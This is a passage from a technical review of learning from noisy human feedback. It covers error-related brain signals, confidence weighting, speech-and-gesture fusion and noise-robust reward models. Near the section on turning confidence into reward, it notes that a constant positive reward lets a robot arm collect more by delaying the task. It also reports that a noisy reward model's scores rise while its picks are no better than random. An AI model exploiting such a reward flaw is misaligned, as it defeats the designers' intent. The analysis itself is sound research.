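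The comparison doesn't show that labelled examples are a bad way to start, because the calibrated classifiers had two disadvantages. A session of 200 examples contains only 40 responses to wrong moves, which is very few for a model with 34 features. The calibrated classifiers also stopped learning after calibration, whereas the self-calibrating device updated its classifier at every step. A calibrated classifier that kept learning would have done better.

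In one run with signals of 80% quality, the device finished its first task after 85 steps, when a 400-step calibration session would have been about a fifth complete.

### Eight people and a live cursor

Recorded signals can't react to what the device does. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tested the approach live with eight people. Each watched a cursor make 500 moves on the grid over about 50 minutes, and the target changed whenever the cursor settled on one.

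The meanings were partly known in this case, because brain responses to errors have more power on average than responses to correct actions. Iturrate and colleagues multiplied each goal's score by the average power of the signals labelled "wrong" under that goal, divided by the average power of those labelled "right". This favours the correct reading over the one with the two meanings swapped.

They also used each person's signals to simulate what would have happened with standard calibration. The averages were:

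| | Self-calibration, live | Standard calibration, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration signals | 0 | 202 |
| Moves until the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets in 500 moves | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets in 500 moves | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Each target after the first took about 60 moves. Self-calibration clearly got more done in the time available, but 12 of the 67 targets it reached (18%) were wrong, compared with about 2% in the simulated alternative. Skipping calibration may be worth that error rate in a game or a speller with a delete key, but it would not be in a wheelchair. Results also varied widely between people, with one person's cursor reaching 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, and another's reaching two of each.

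Iturrate and colleagues suggest that early decoders were unstable, that a device that reaches more targets has more chances to fail, and that people may have been confused when the cursor moved to gather information instead of heading for the target. Having more chances to fail can't explain the higher share of wrong targets. Confusion about the cursor's movements would not show up in simulations with recorded signals, where the device hardly ever got its first task wrong.

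A wrong target also corrupts the decoder, because the device relabels its past signals to fit that target. Even so, more than 90% of the labels were correct for every person, including those whose signals were hard to decode. Neighbouring goals imply the same label for most moves, so mistaking one for the other leaves most labels unchanged. For five people, the self-labelled decoder was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, accuracy fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

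Training on other people's data is another way to skip the calibration session. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compared muscle-signal controllers trained across hundreds of users with controllers calibrated to the individual. The calibrated controllers were more accurate on recorded data, but in live use the cross-user controllers completed a comparable share of tasks and moved the cursor more directly. The muscle signals steer the cursor and are not feedback on its behaviour, so the result may not carry over to error-related potentials. Still, it suggests caution about ranking decoders by their accuracy on recordings, as most of the comparisons above do.

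### From 25 goals to a continuous space

With only 25 goals, each one can have its own classifier. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) extended the idea to targets that form a continuum. People memorised a face and then watched a rapid series of other faces while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The algorithm, CURSOR, has to find the memorised face without any labelled responses.

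A generative model represents each face as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and CURSOR assumes that brain responses reflect how far a face is from the target. For any candidate target, CURSOR calculates the distance to every face shown, trains a model to predict those distances from the brain signals, and measures the prediction error on signals held back from training. It then repeats this with the signals shuffled. The candidate's score is the shuffled error divided by the unshuffled error.

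The shuffling prevents false winners. A candidate far from every face shown is almost equally far from all of them, so its distances are easy to predict even if the brain signals contain no information. Dividing by the real error cancels this advantage.

The scores correlated with people's judgements of similarity, and CURSOR could generate faces that were indistinguishable from the target in a test with 53 people. However, the researchers used simulated sessions rather than live ones. They built 170 datasets from 9,234 responses by 29 people, replacing the original faces with new ones at the same distances from a single target. To search freely for the best face, they also compressed the space from 512 dimensions to ten.

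Najar and colleagues avoid the list in a different way. Their robot learns what unlabelled gestures mean while it learns a task, using a predefined reward function, a person's evaluative feedback, or both. If turning left works well in the places where the teacher makes a certain gesture, the robot infers that the gesture means "turn left" and can then follow it in places it has not yet explored. Like REPaIR, this method needs an independent indication of success.

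### What happens when the assumptions fail

Grizou's 2014 thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, states the central assumption that the robot has a limited set of task hypotheses, one of which is the task the user wants. If that task is missing, the robot will pick whichever hypothesis gives the most consistent interpretation of the user's signals.

Estimating the error rate at the same time makes this mistake harder to notice. The two neighbouring goals at the eastern edge of the grid imply different labels for 12 of the 125 moves. Suppose the true goal is not on the list but its neighbour is, the device moves at random, and the recogniser misreads 20% of signals. About 26% of the labels will then contradict the neighbour. A learner given the 20% error rate could detect the excess after roughly 200 signals, but one that estimates the rate will put it at about 26% and assign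 more and more probability to the neighbour.

The meanings of the signals also have to stay the same. If a person swaps "dog" and "cat" halfway through a session, each word will have followed right moves about as often as wrong ones, and the true goal will look no more consistent with the signals than a random guess. Changing the target partway through causes similar problems. Iturrate and colleagues warn that it could greatly delay the decision and leave the decoder with bad labels.

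They suggest combining the two approaches, with a few minutes of standard calibration followed by self-calibration. Even a short labelled session could show which signals mean "wrong", which would rule out the mirror-image reading. It would also give a rough error rate that doesn't depend on the task list, although detecting a missing neighbour would require a much more precise estimate.

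## Using the recogniser's confidence in each signal

A learner that assumes a single error rate gives a clearly spoken "wrong" and a mumbled one the same influence. Most recognisers attach a probability to each label, and the learner can use it to weight the signals. For the cursor that found its goal from brain responses, the update rule used the decoder's probability for each move instead of a fixed error rate.

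### What a probability adds to a label

Suppose a recogniser is 80% accurate overall, but assigns a probability of 95% to half its labels and 65% to the other half, and both probabilities are correct. A learner given only the labels multiplies the odds in favour of the task each label supports by 4. If it is also given the probabilities, it multiplies them by 19 after a clear signal (0.95/0.05) and by only 1.9 after an unclear one. The average evidence per discriminating signal, calculated as before, rises from 0.83 to 1.42, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about three signals instead of six.

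Weighting labels by confidence can also reverse a majority vote. Suppose a person judges the same move three times, and the recogniser outputs "right" twice with 60% confidence and "wrong" once with 95%. The two "right" labels multiply the odds of "right" by 1.5 each, or 2.25 together, while the "wrong" label multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 19. "Wrong" is therefore about eight times as likely as "right".

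A classifier's probability usually reflects how common each label was in its training data, and the learner has to remove that influence. Suppose 20% of the actions in the training recordings were wrong, and the classifier gives a new brain response a 50% chance of meaning "wrong". The response has moved the odds of "wrong" from 1:4 to 1:1, multiplying them by 4. A learner that treats 50% as "no information" therefore discards evidence as strong as a label from an 80%-accurate recogniser.

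### When to believe the probability

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the recogniser is correct. Of all the labels it outputs with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. (This is a different sense of the word from the one in "calibration session".)

An overconfident recogniser causes the same problem as assuming too low an error rate. If its stated confidence is 95% but it is correct only 80% of the time, two misread signals in a row put the odds at 361 to 1 against the true task, instead of the 16 to 1 that accurate confidence would give. Cancelling these two errors would take about ten correct signals at 65% confidence.

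Calibration alone doesn't make a recogniser useful. If a robot gets 20% of its actions wrong, a recogniser that gives every action a 20% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the wrong actions from the right ones. The Brier loss penalises both poor calibration and this inability to distinguish. It is (p − y)², where p is the probability given to an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The recogniser that always outputs 20% has an average loss of 0.16, and a perfect one has a loss of zero. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss because accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. If the probability of the correct label rises from 55% to 95%, accuracy stays the same, but the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.0025.

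To check calibration, a designer can group held-out signals by the recogniser's confidence and compare each group's accuracy with that confidence. A session of 400 signals allows only a rough check, because if it is split into ten groups of 40, an accuracy near 80% in any group has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### A robot arm that learns how widely to pass a glass

Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, built decoder confidence into inverse reinforcement learning. Their robot arm could already avoid obstacles by itself, but it had to learn how each person wanted it to do so, since some people are happy with a close pass and others find it alarming. Two parameters control the path, one setting the safety margin around the obstacle and the other setting how strongly the obstacle bends the path.

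Thirteen people took part, eight in a first experiment and five in a second. In the first, the arm moved from side to side past a wine glass.

1. Each person watched about 400 passes with random parameters, over 40 minutes. They held a joystick to keep the arm moving and released it if the movement looked risky, which made the arm swerve away from the glass. They released it on about 27% of passes. These recordings trained a decoder for that person's error-related potentials.
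2. The arm then made three or five new passes, again with random parameters, and the decoder estimated the probability P(ErrP) that each one had provoked an error response.
3. The learner fitted a reward function to these passes, giving each a weight of w = 1 − P(ErrP).
4. It searched for the two parameters that best matched this reward, used them for the next pass, and updated the reward as more passes came in. Each new set of parameters took 10 to 40 seconds to compute.

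The reward function was a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve or surface to data without a fixed formula. Its inputs were three bell-shaped functions of different widths centred on the glass, so high reward formed a ring around it. If L_i is the log-likelihood for pass i, the learner maximised

Σ_i w_i · L_i.

Multiplying a pass's log-likelihood by 0.35 has the same effect as counting that pass 0.35 times. A weight of 1 counts the pass fully, and a weight of 0 excludes it.

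In the second experiment, the arm picked up objects and moved them between four positions with obstacles in between. The learner kept separate preferences for eight situations, depending on the target and on whether the arm was holding something. Batzianoulis and colleagues measured success by how often people released the joystick:

| Task | With random parameters | With learned parameters |
|---|---|---|
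| Pass a wine glass | 60 of 224 passes (27%) | 9 of 336 (3%) |
| Pick and place | 41 of 192 movements (21%) | 24 of 320 (8%) |

(The described protocol would give these totals with seven and four people rather than eight and five, so the counts may leave out one person from each experiment.) Starting from three passes worked about as well as starting from five, with correction rates of 2.2% and 2.5% in the wine-glass task.

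The researchers knew from the joystick what each person thought, but the learner never received this information. It relied on the decoder, which was 83% accurate during learning when it examined the response at the moment of release. In practice, the decoder had to scan the whole movement without knowing when a response might occur, and its accuracy fell to 70%. People released the joystick on only about one trial in six during this phase, so a decoder that never detected an error would have been around 84% accurate.

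The decoder might also have been helped by brain activity from the movement of letting go of the joystick. In a control experiment, six people gave usable data both while using the joystick and while someone else held it. Their average error responses were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. This makes it less likely that the decoder was only detecting a hand movement, although six people is a small sample for ruling out a difference.

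### What protected the arm from misreadings

Batzianoulis and colleagues conclude that the weighted method is highly tolerant of decoder errors, and they illustrate this with individual cases. In one case, the decoder gave three passes weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35, although they followed nearly the same path. The learned path still ran close to all three.

A weighted average of passing distances, though much simpler than a Gaussian process, shows why the low weight did so little harm. Suppose the arm passed the glass at 20, 22 and 21 cm. The average is 21 cm whether the third pass has a weight of 0.35 or 1, so a false alarm about a pass that resembles the others removes very little information.

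In another case, the decoder missed an error, which is a harder test. The person interrupted a pass, but the decoder gave it a weight of 0.84, similar to the weight of a pass the person had accepted. If the two accepted passes were at 20 and 22 cm and the rejected one was at 8 cm, equal weights would give an average of about 17 cm, closer to the glass than either accepted pass. In the experiment, however, the learned path stayed near the accepted passes.

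The weights can't explain that result, because the bad pass had about as much weight as a good one. The Gaussian process may have favoured the region where two passes agreed. Releasing the joystick also made the arm swerve, which may have helped by adding a sharp turn away from the obstacle to the rejected path.

The large drop in corrections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison was with random parameters. Suppose a single number sets the passing distance, the arm draws it uniformly at random, and the person dislikes the closest 27%. A learner that ignored brain signals and averaged the first three distances would land in the disliked range only 9% of the time, or 4% with five passes, since averages are less extreme than single draws. The measured rates were lower still, so the decoder may well have helped, but the main text doesn't compare its weights with equal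 weights. The researchers also didn't vary the decoder's error rate to see when learning would fail.

The differences between people suggest that decoder errors did matter. People with less accurate decoders corrected the arm more often. The correlation between accuracy and how often people made corrections was −0.66 for continuous accuracy and −0.77 for accuracy at the moment of release. Part of this relationship could arise even if decoder errors didn't cause more corrections. If a decoder misses errors more often than it raises false alarms, making more corrections will itself lower a person's measured accuracy.

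There is better evidence that the arm learned something specific to each person. Batzianoulis and colleagues show the arm's final paths for two people, with four separate rounds of learning for each. Each person's paths were consistent across rounds, and one person's ran closer to the glass than the other's, whereas averages of random passes would not differ consistently between people.

### A rejected path still attracts

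The weights also limit what the arm can learn from rejection. A pass the person disliked should be evidence against rewards that favour such passes, but here it is only weaker evidence for them.

Suppose the learner is deciding whether a person is cautious and wants the arm to keep well clear of the glass, or daring and doesn't mind a close pass. A close pass is four times as likely under the daring reward. The arm makes one, and the decoder is 90% sure that the person disliked it. With a weight of 0.1, the pass multiplies the odds in favour of "daring" by 4^0.1, or about 1.15, which moves the learner slightly in the wrong direction.

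The rule from the goal-finding cursor would handle this correctly. If a cautious person would approve of a close pass 10% of the time and a daring one 90% of the time, the response has a likelihood of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 under "cautious" and 0.18 under "daring", which moves the odds towards "cautious" by a factor of 4.6. If the decoder were undecided, at 50%, this rule would leave the odds unchanged, whereas weighting would still count the pass as half an endorsement, even though the arm had picked it at random.

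Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number does not change which reward maximises the sum. Three passes with a weight of 0.1 each produce the same reward as three passes with a weight of 1. Even so, if the person hates all the starting passes, the arm will learn to imitate them. This would rarely have happened in the wine-glass experiment, where the chance of three rejected passes in a row was about 2%, but it would be common in a task where most random behaviour is bad.

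One person's first five passes show a mild version of the problem. The decoder gave four of them low weights and the other a weight of 1, and the learned path ran between that pass and the four with low weights. Using rejection as evidence would have justified moving the path further from those four.

### Combining two channels

A person can say "left" and point left at the same time. If the speech and gesture recognisers make independent errors, and "left" and "right" were equally likely beforehand, the learner can multiply the recognisers' odds. If the speech recogniser outputs "left" with 80% confidence, its odds are 4 to 1. If the gesture recogniser also outputs "left", with 70% confidence, its odds are 2.3 to 1, and the combined odds are 9.3 to 1, or 90%. If the gesture recogniser instead outputs "right" with 70% confidence, the learner divides 4 by 2.3, which gives odds of 1.7 to 1,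 or 63%, for "left".

When some labels are more common than others, multiplying the raw probabilities counts the base rate once for every channel instead of once overall. Suppose, as before, that 20% of actions are wrong, and that two recognisers each give a 50% chance of "wrong". Each signal alone moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, multiplying them by 4, so the two together bring the odds to 4:1, or 80%. Multiplying the two 50% figures and renormalising would give only 50%.

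The independence assumption is more troublesome. Speech recognisers using two microphones in a noisy room will tend to get the same words wrong, and a person who turns away may make both their speech and their gestures harder to recognise. Suppose two recognisers are each 80% accurate, but half the time one of them copies the other's result. When they agree, they are correct 86% of the time. A learner that assumed they were independent would multiply their odds and get 94%. Over three signals on which both agree, the true odds are 216 to 1, but the learner would calculate 4,096 to 1.

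Independence here means independence given what the person intended. Two objects can be hard to tell apart by both speech and pointing, because their names sound alike and they are close together. This violates the assumption only if a misheard word also makes a misread gesture more likely.

Every channel carries the same judgement, so the person's own mistakes affect all of them. The learner should therefore combine the channels first and then allow for the teacher error rate, α. With α = 10% and two agreeing recognisers that are each 80% accurate, the intended label is 94% certain, and the chance that the judgement is correct is 85%. If the learner builds the human error into each channel before multiplying, it puts that chance at 89%. Adding more agreeing channels would push this estimate towards 100%, although the true chance cannot exceed 90%.

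### Speech with gesture

The best-known experiments on using the recogniser's confidence concern interactive rather than inverse reinforcement learning. In them, the person's advice only suggests which action the robot should take next, and the robot also receives rewards from its environment.

In *Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2016), Cruz, Parisi and colleagues taught a simulated robot to clean a table using seven commands. Speech confidence measured how closely the recognised sounds matched the command, and gesture confidence was the share of the last five predictions that agreed, so neither score is a probability of being correct.

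When the channels disagreed, the robot took the label with the higher confidence. To get the combined confidence, it added 1 to the sum of the two confidences if the labels matched, or to their difference if they did not. It then took the logarithm and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. The table compares this rule with multiplication and simple averaging, for confidences of 80% and 70%. The calculations for seven labels assume that each recogniser spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other six labels.

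| Rule | Same label | Different labels (figure for the 80% label) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, two possible labels | 75% | 55% |
| Multiplying, two possible labels | 90% | 63% |
| Multiplying, seven possible labels | 98% | 56% |
| Cruz and colleagues, 2016 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the channels' confidences can make the learner more certain than its better channel alone, which averaging cannot do. Agreement is especially strong evidence with seven labels, because independent errors would rarely fall on the same label. The 2016 rule gives far lower confidence when the channels disagree.

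The robot ignored advice whose combined confidence was below a threshold, and 0.25 worked best of the four that Cruz and colleagues tried. At that threshold, the average reward reached about 0.4 with advice from both channels, compared with about 0.3 with either alone, and the robot learned in fewer episodes. But the experiment is a weak test of whether a second channel corrects errors, because the recordings contained very few misread commands. The speech recogniser mistook one "get" for "go home", with a confidence of 0.5, and classified everything else correctly.

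Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018), in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, added a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, so that the robot could avoid states that would prevent it from finishing the task. They compared four conditions, and the robot performed best with both the network and the audiovisual advice. Knowledge of the task can also be used to check a recogniser's output, since a command that would prevent the robot from finishing the task is more likely to be a misreading.

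Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, replaced the 2018 robot's fusion rule with multiplication of the full probability distributions. They also removed actions that were impossible in the current state, then sampled an action from the combined probabilities. The new rule matters most when the recognisers disagree. Suppose there are four actions, and one recogniser gives "left" 70% while the other gives "right" 70%, each splitting the remaining 30% evenly among the other three actions. Multiplying gives "left" and "right" 44% each. The older rule gives a confidence of zero and loses the information that the answer is very likely one of the two.

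They tested both rules on a simulated four-by-four grid with simulated recognisers giving advice in the first ten episodes:

| Simulated recognisers | Result |
|---|---|
| Both correct | Both rules beat learning without advice, with no significant difference between them |
| One correct, one swaps left and right | Multiplying learned faster than the older rule |
| One correct, one also swaps up and down | Multiplying still helped, but the older rule was no better than no advice |
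| As above, but both fail 20% of the time | Multiplying still learned fastest, and a third recogniser that was correct 60% of the time helped further |

If a recogniser always swapped left and right, a learner with its confusion matrix could recover the intended direction every time. Multiplying the recogniser's raw probabilities by the other channel's instead counts its confident mistakes as evidence, so the robot succeeds only because the other channel is good and the environment rewards it for reaching the goal. Trick and colleagues did not test whether combining the channels worked better than using the good one alone.

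They then had ten people use speech and pointing to teach a real robot arm to prepare pancake batter. They deliberately included items that were easy to confuse, such as a packet of flour next to a flower, and a "roll" and a "bowl". With the recognisers' probabilities multiplied, the robot learned faster than with the older rule for six people and about as fast for the other four. For those four, one recogniser was accurate and confident about the flour while the other was unsure, so both rules used the accurate one. For one of the six, the gesture recogniser favoured the flower, while the less confident speech recogniser favoured the flour. The older rule followed the more confident recogniser and often failed, whereas sampling from the combined probabilities made the correct answer more likely.

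Trick and colleagues leave correlated recognisers to future work, and suggest having the robot request more information when the combined advice is too uncertain.

### When an extra channel makes things worse

Adding brain signals to an existing predictor can improve predictions on average while making many individual ones worse. Yu and colleagues measured this on three public datasets. As a control, they paired each moment with brain activity from a different moment.

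| What the system predicts | Brier loss without EEG | With EEG | With mismatched EEG | Predictions that EEG did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a robot chose the wrong target (16 people) | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.237 | 31% |
| Whether a robot's action was wrong (12 people) | 0.256 | 0.193 | 0.300 | 29% |
| Whether the person or the robot acts next (11 people) | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.152 | 44% |

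The mismatched signals made every result worse, so the improvements in the first two rows came from the brain activity and not just from a larger model. Shuffling the decoder's weights between passes would have been an equally simple test for the robot arm and the wine glass.

Some harm to individual predictions is unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated channel is wrong 30% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A designer can hope to avoid harm that was predictable from the signals available at the time. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how much the EEG would reduce the loss at each moment, and used the EEG only for the 40% of moments with the highest estimates. This kept 69% and 87% of the average improvement on the first two datasets. On the third, the loss fell by 0.0020, compared with 0.0006 when they used the EEG every time.

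The third result suggests that the original combination sometimes gave the EEG too much weight. If the combined probabilities had been as good as the inputs allowed, ignoring the EEG at chosen moments could not have reduced the expected loss. The gain is very small, though, and on the first two datasets, using the EEG every time was still better than using it 40% of the time.

### Turning confidence into a reward

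*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) also uses 1 − P(ErrP), but as a reward for each step instead of a weight on a whole path. The method is reinforcement learning, not inverse reinforcement learning. A simulated arm had to move a can past obstacles, and it received this reward in addition to a sparse one for success and collisions. The study used recorded brain responses from 12 people.

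Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain-derived reward, compared with 0% with the sparse reward alone and 54% with a detailed reward written by hand. Of the three weights tried for the brain-derived part, the largest, 0.7, gave the best returns.

With a reward of 1 − P(ErrP), the arm receives some reward at every step, even when the decoder puts the probability of an error close to 1. A constant bonus is harmless if the task goes on forever, but if success ends the episode, the arm can collect more reward by delaying. The same group's follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used 0.5 − P(ErrP), which is zero when P(ErrP) is 0.5 and negative when an error is more likely than not.

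| Weight on the brain-derived reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Results varied widely between runs, so the order of neighbouring weights is uncertain. The arm had the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5, which suggests that it had become too cautious to finish the task. The best weight here is less than half the best one in the earlier study, but they are not directly comparable because the reward formulas differ. A designer who converts confidence into reward has to find this balance again for each task. In Bayesian inference, a calibrated probability already determines how much each signal should count.

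It is also unclear what information either arm received from the recorded responses. The 12 people had watched a different robot, so a response can be informative about the simulated arm only if the software selects it to match what the arm has just done. The follow-up describes streaming the recordings in sequence, and neither paper explains how responses were matched to the arm's actions. The results are therefore better evidence about reward design than about how a live observer would affect learning.

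In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) paired each brain recording with the robot action that the person had watched or controlled. The recordings came from 21 people and used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures slow changes in blood flow in the brain. Their decoder estimated whether each action was good, and its confidence scaled an adjustment to the learning algorithm.

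The adjustment helped most when applied to the estimated action values. It helped a little when applied to how often the learner revisited an experience, and barely helped when applied to the reward.

They also deliberately flipped some of the decoder's labels, which the wine-glass study did not do. As the share of flipped labels rose, the benefit of adjusting the action values over the baseline shrank, which indicates that the brain signals contributed to it. But once half of a two-class decoder's labels are flipped, they carry no information about the action. Even at that level, robots that learned from people who only watched did about as well as robots with an unaltered three-class decoder, and those robots beat the baseline in most conditions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the adjustment itself, regardless of the brain signal.

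## Training reward models on labels that may be flipped

The grid device can score every task hypothesis because there are only 25. For most real tasks nobody can list all the hypotheses, so designers use hundreds or thousands of labels to train a neural network, called a reward model, to output a reward for any behaviour. When a label has only two possible values, misrecognising it always flips it, for example from "A is better" to "B is better" or from "right" to "wrong".

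### How flips shrink the learned reward

Suppose a person compares behaviours A and B, and Δr is the total reward of A minus that of B. With two options, the softmax model says that the person picks A with probability σ(Δr) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δr)), where σ is the logistic function. If the recogniser flips a share ε of the answers, the record shows A when the person picked A and the recogniser read it correctly, or when the person picked B and the recogniser misread it:

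P(record shows A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δr) + ε(1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr).

However much better A is, the probability that the recorded label favours A never exceeds 1 − ε. A reward model that ignores flips fits the reward gap that would produce the recorded share of labels without any flips, so the fitted gap cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). At a 20% error rate, that limit is 1.39.

| True reward gap | Person picks the better behaviour | Record shows the better behaviour | Gap that an uncorrected model fits |
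|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 1.38 |

The larger gaps are still larger, but they have shrunk much more than the small ones, and collecting more labels doesn't restore them. This matters when a robot has to trade one outcome against another. Suppose a fast route is worth 1 more than a slow one, and a collision lowers the reward by 6. The robot should take the fast route if it adds less than a 17% risk of collision. If people compare fast with slow and collision with no collision, an uncorrected model learns gaps of 0.57 and 1.38, and the robot will accept a risk of up to 41%.

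Researchers usually test a reward model by how often it prefers the better of two options, which can miss the damage from flipped labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% halved the average reward gap between the two answers for a small network, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. Wu then had the models pick the best of up to 64 answers. A model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

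### Two corrections that use the flip rate

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the labels. The standard loss for a label is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. One remedy is to put the flip rate into p, just as the noisy likelihood does for a list of tasks:

loss = −ln[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr)],

where Δr is now the gap in favour of the recorded choice. An 80% share in the record no longer limits the gap, because the formula attributes the other 20% to the recogniser. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at the same loss, apart from a constant.

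Another remedy keeps the original loss and corrects it afterwards. It comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013). Let ℓ(A) be the loss if the label is A, and ℓ(B) the loss if it is B. When the record shows A, the learner uses

[(1 − ε)ℓ(A) − εℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

instead of ℓ(A), and it does the reverse when the record shows B. At a 20% error rate, this is 1.33ℓ(A) − 0.33ℓ(B).

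Suppose the network gives A a probability of 90%, so that ℓ(A) = 0.105 and ℓ(B) = 2.303. The corrected loss is −0.627 if the record shows A and 3.035 if it shows B. If the person meant A, the record shows A 80% of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105. A perfect recogniser would have given the same loss, so the estimator is unbiased. The general version allows a different flip rate for each label, so it also works for a brain-signal decoder whose miss and false-alarm rates differ.

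The corrected loss is right on average, but its individual values vary widely, and dividing by 1 − 2ε spreads them further as the flip rate ε approaches 50%. Compared with a 20% flip rate, a learner needs more than 13 times as many labels at 40%, and about 56 times as many at 45%, to average out the noise from flips equally well. On one of Natarajan and colleagues' test sets, which has only 270 examples, their corrected classifier was 83% accurate with 20% of labels flipped but 57% accurate with 40% flipped. Always guessing the more common class would score 56%. On easily separated artificial data, the same method was 98.5% accurate with 40% flipped.

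The two remedies treat surprising labels in opposite ways. This table shows how strongly one label pulls the reward gap towards itself at a 20% error rate:

| Loss | Model strongly contradicts the label (gap −5) | Model undecided (gap 0) | Model strongly agrees (gap +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Flip rate in the likelihood | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

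When the likelihood includes the flip rate, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on it. This protects well against flipped labels but also makes a confident mistake hard to undo. If the model scores the better option 5 lower than the worse one, and 80% of new labels contradict it, those labels correct it about 50 times less strongly than they would a model trained without the flip rate.

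The unbiased correction keeps pulling even when the model already agrees. A flexible network can therefore lower its loss without limit by growing ever more certain of each recorded label, including the flipped ones. This may be why it does worse in practice. Wang and colleagues compared both remedies with an uncorrected model and with label smoothing, which trains a network towards, say, 80% certainty in each label instead of 100%. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged whether the pick was better than the language model's ordinary answer. These are the average win rates over two language models and two datasets:

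| Labels flipped at random | Uncorrected | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | Flip rate in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 40% | 61.5% | 63.2% | 64.5% | 70.0% |

The flips were added to whatever errors the human labels already contained, so the first row is not free of noise. Label smoothing hardly helped, which is unsurprising because it shrinks the reward gaps further. With 20% flips, adding 20% smoothing lowers the ceiling on the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.75.

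### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Both remedies need a value for ε. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes estimating how labels become corrupted as brittle for reward models with high-dimensional inputs. However, Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right optimum if the assumed rate is too high, so a designer could pick a high value instead of estimating ε.

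The proof, however, assumes that one answer in every pair is better with certainty. If people choose less consistently when the options are close, as in the softmax model, assuming too much noise distorts the reward. Suppose the true flip rate is 20% and the designer assumes 30%. Under the designer's formula, at most 70% of recorded labels can favour the better answer. Any true reward gap above 1.6 produces a higher share than that, so training makes the estimated gap as large as possible, and the model can no longer distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 6.

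Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used simulations with graded preferences to measure how overestimating label noise affects the estimated reward. With no flips, the relative error of the estimated reward was 0.16 for an uncorrected learner, 0.31 for one with a flip rate in its likelihood, and 0.45 for one with the unbiased correction. Overestimating the noise can therefore increase the error, although the increase may be small when most comparisons have an obvious answer.

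Some losses can be used without knowing the flip rate. If the losses for the two labels always add up to a constant K, flipping labels at rate ε changes the average loss from ℓ to (1 − 2ε)ℓ + εK, so the same model minimises both for any ε below 50%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies this idea to preference learning. One such loss is 1 − p, where p is again the probability of the recorded label. However, this loss ignores the size of the majority. If people pick A 73% of the time, the network minimises the loss by predicting A with certainty, so it learns which option is better but not by how much.

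### Filtering suspect labels

A third approach is to find the flipped labels and remove them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a flipped label usually has a higher loss than a correct one. A filter keeps the labels with a low loss and drops the rest. Some filters also reverse the labels with the highest loss, since the opposite of a flipped binary label is correct.

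A filter needs a fairly good model to start with, and either a threshold or the share of labels to drop. Even a perfect model can't identify every flip. Suppose the recogniser flips 20% of answers and the learner knows the true reward. If a label contradicts a true gap of 1, there is a 40% chance that it was flipped and a 60% chance that the person really made that choice. A flip is the more likely explanation only for gaps above 1.39, which is also the ceiling derived earlier. For a gap of 4, the chance of a flip is 93%. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably recover every flip from one label per comparison when many of the comparisons are close.

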